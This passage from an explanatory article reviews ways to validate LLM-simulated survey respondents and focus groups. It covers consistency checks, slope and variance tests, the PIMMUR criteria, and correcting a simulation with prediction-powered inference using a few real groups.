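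One check is whether a model's answers for an "average" person fall between its answers for men and for women, as they logically should. They did in only 20 per cent of 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic. Another is whether answers stay stable when the developer updates the model, and GPT-3.5's changed significantly between versions. The last is whether the answers fit common knowledge. Simulated men and women should agree that "A circle is round" is harmless and differ over claims about abortion, but no model produced both results.

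A group version of this last check would take almost no effort. Simulated groups should agree at once that a circle is round, and some groups should still disagree about abortion after an hour. Passing this check would prove little, but a simulation that failed it wouldn't be worth testing against people.

Tigre and Souto (2026) use the same asymmetry in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*. Checks without human data can lead to a verdict of "Walk Away" but never to "Trust". In one check, several models rank customer segments. A rank correlation below 0.50 between any two models ends the process, while one above 0.80 only allows it to continue. This is sensible because models often make the same mistakes.

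Their main check with human data is a slope, which measures how much real ratings rise for each one-point rise in simulated ones. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope outside the range from 0.5 to 1.5 rules out using the simulation for that segment. In their example, the simulation can be trusted for young urban women (1.12) but needs correction for suburban men aged 35 to 44 (0.73), although both slopes are within the range. For rural women over 55 (0.48), the company should rely on its survey alone.

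Checking only the slope can miss two errors that matter for focus groups. The slope could be 1 even if every simulated rating were two points too high. It could also be 1 if the simulated panel varied much less than real people, because good forecasts made from limited information vary less than the outcomes they predict. A company that checked only the slope could therefore put together a simulated group with no opponents in it.

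Wu and colleagues ask researchers to report variance as well as the mean, and to check it more thoroughly when the research question depends on differences between people. Among 21 simulation studies, 14 compared the mean with human or other real-world data, and only nine of those checked the variance. Where the variance is too low, Wu and colleagues would limit claims to broad patterns in the group as a whole. They set no numerical threshold for this, so researchers have to choose their own.

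| Scheme | Human data | Limits | Covers interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumann and colleagues | optional | a statistical test for each check | no |
| Tigre and Souto | necessary for "Trust" | numerical thresholds | no |
| Wu and colleagues | necessary where available | none | yes |
| *The PIMMUR Principles* | necessary for claims about people | six yes-or-no criteria | yes |

The last scheme requires varied personas, real interaction, lasting memory, neutral instructions, participants who can't guess the purpose, and comparison with human data. Only 14 of the 576 simulations met all six criteria. None of the four schemes includes a control without discussion or treats the group as the unit of analysis, so a focus group test has to add both.

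### Correcting a simulation with a few real groups

Instead of asking whether a simulation is good enough to replace people, a researcher can use a small human sample to correct it. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the human result is the base and the simulation adjusts it:

Corrected shift = human average − λ × (simulated average for the same groups − simulated average for further groups)

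Suppose 30 human groups shift by +0.40 and their simulated copies by +0.10. The researcher also simulates 300 more groups, made up of people who filled in the starting questionnaire but never met, and these shift by 0.00. The difference between the two simulated results suggests that the 30 real groups were unusually ready to shift. With λ at 1, the estimate falls to +0.30. λ depends on how well the simulation predicts people, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments on individuals it was typically about 0.11 or 0.12, which would leave the estimate at +0.39.

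Combining simulated answers with human ones has brought only small gains. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, making the combined data equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. The same proportional gain would make 30 focus groups equivalent to about 34. Zhu and colleagues found that correcting the model with a quarter of the human answers halved its error, from 0.224 to 0.112, but human answers alone did almost as well. When the human sample over-represented some kinds of people, correction reduced the error in only 40.7 per cent of trials, and the human answers alone were more accurate on average.

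Correction also has conditions that focus groups may not meet. Tigre and Souto's method requires a list of everyone invited, including those who declined, and a company that buys participants from a recruiter may not have one. The method also assumes that people's opinions don't affect whether they take part, once their known characteristics are accounted for. In simulations that broke this assumption, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value at most 0.2 per cent of the time. Correction can also make some results worse. In one study that Tigre and Souto cite, adjusting the overall average increased the error for women by 58.5 per cent.

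Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate a model's errors would do just as well with the human data alone. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) offers a way to answer this by measuring how much human data another algorithm would need to predict people as well as the model does. If a simulation predicted people as well as an algorithm trained on three real focus groups, a company could compare the cost of running three groups with the cost of validating the simulation.

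However, correcting the average doesn't change the transcript. If a simulated opponent gave in too early, an accurate average won't show what a real opponent would have gone on to say.
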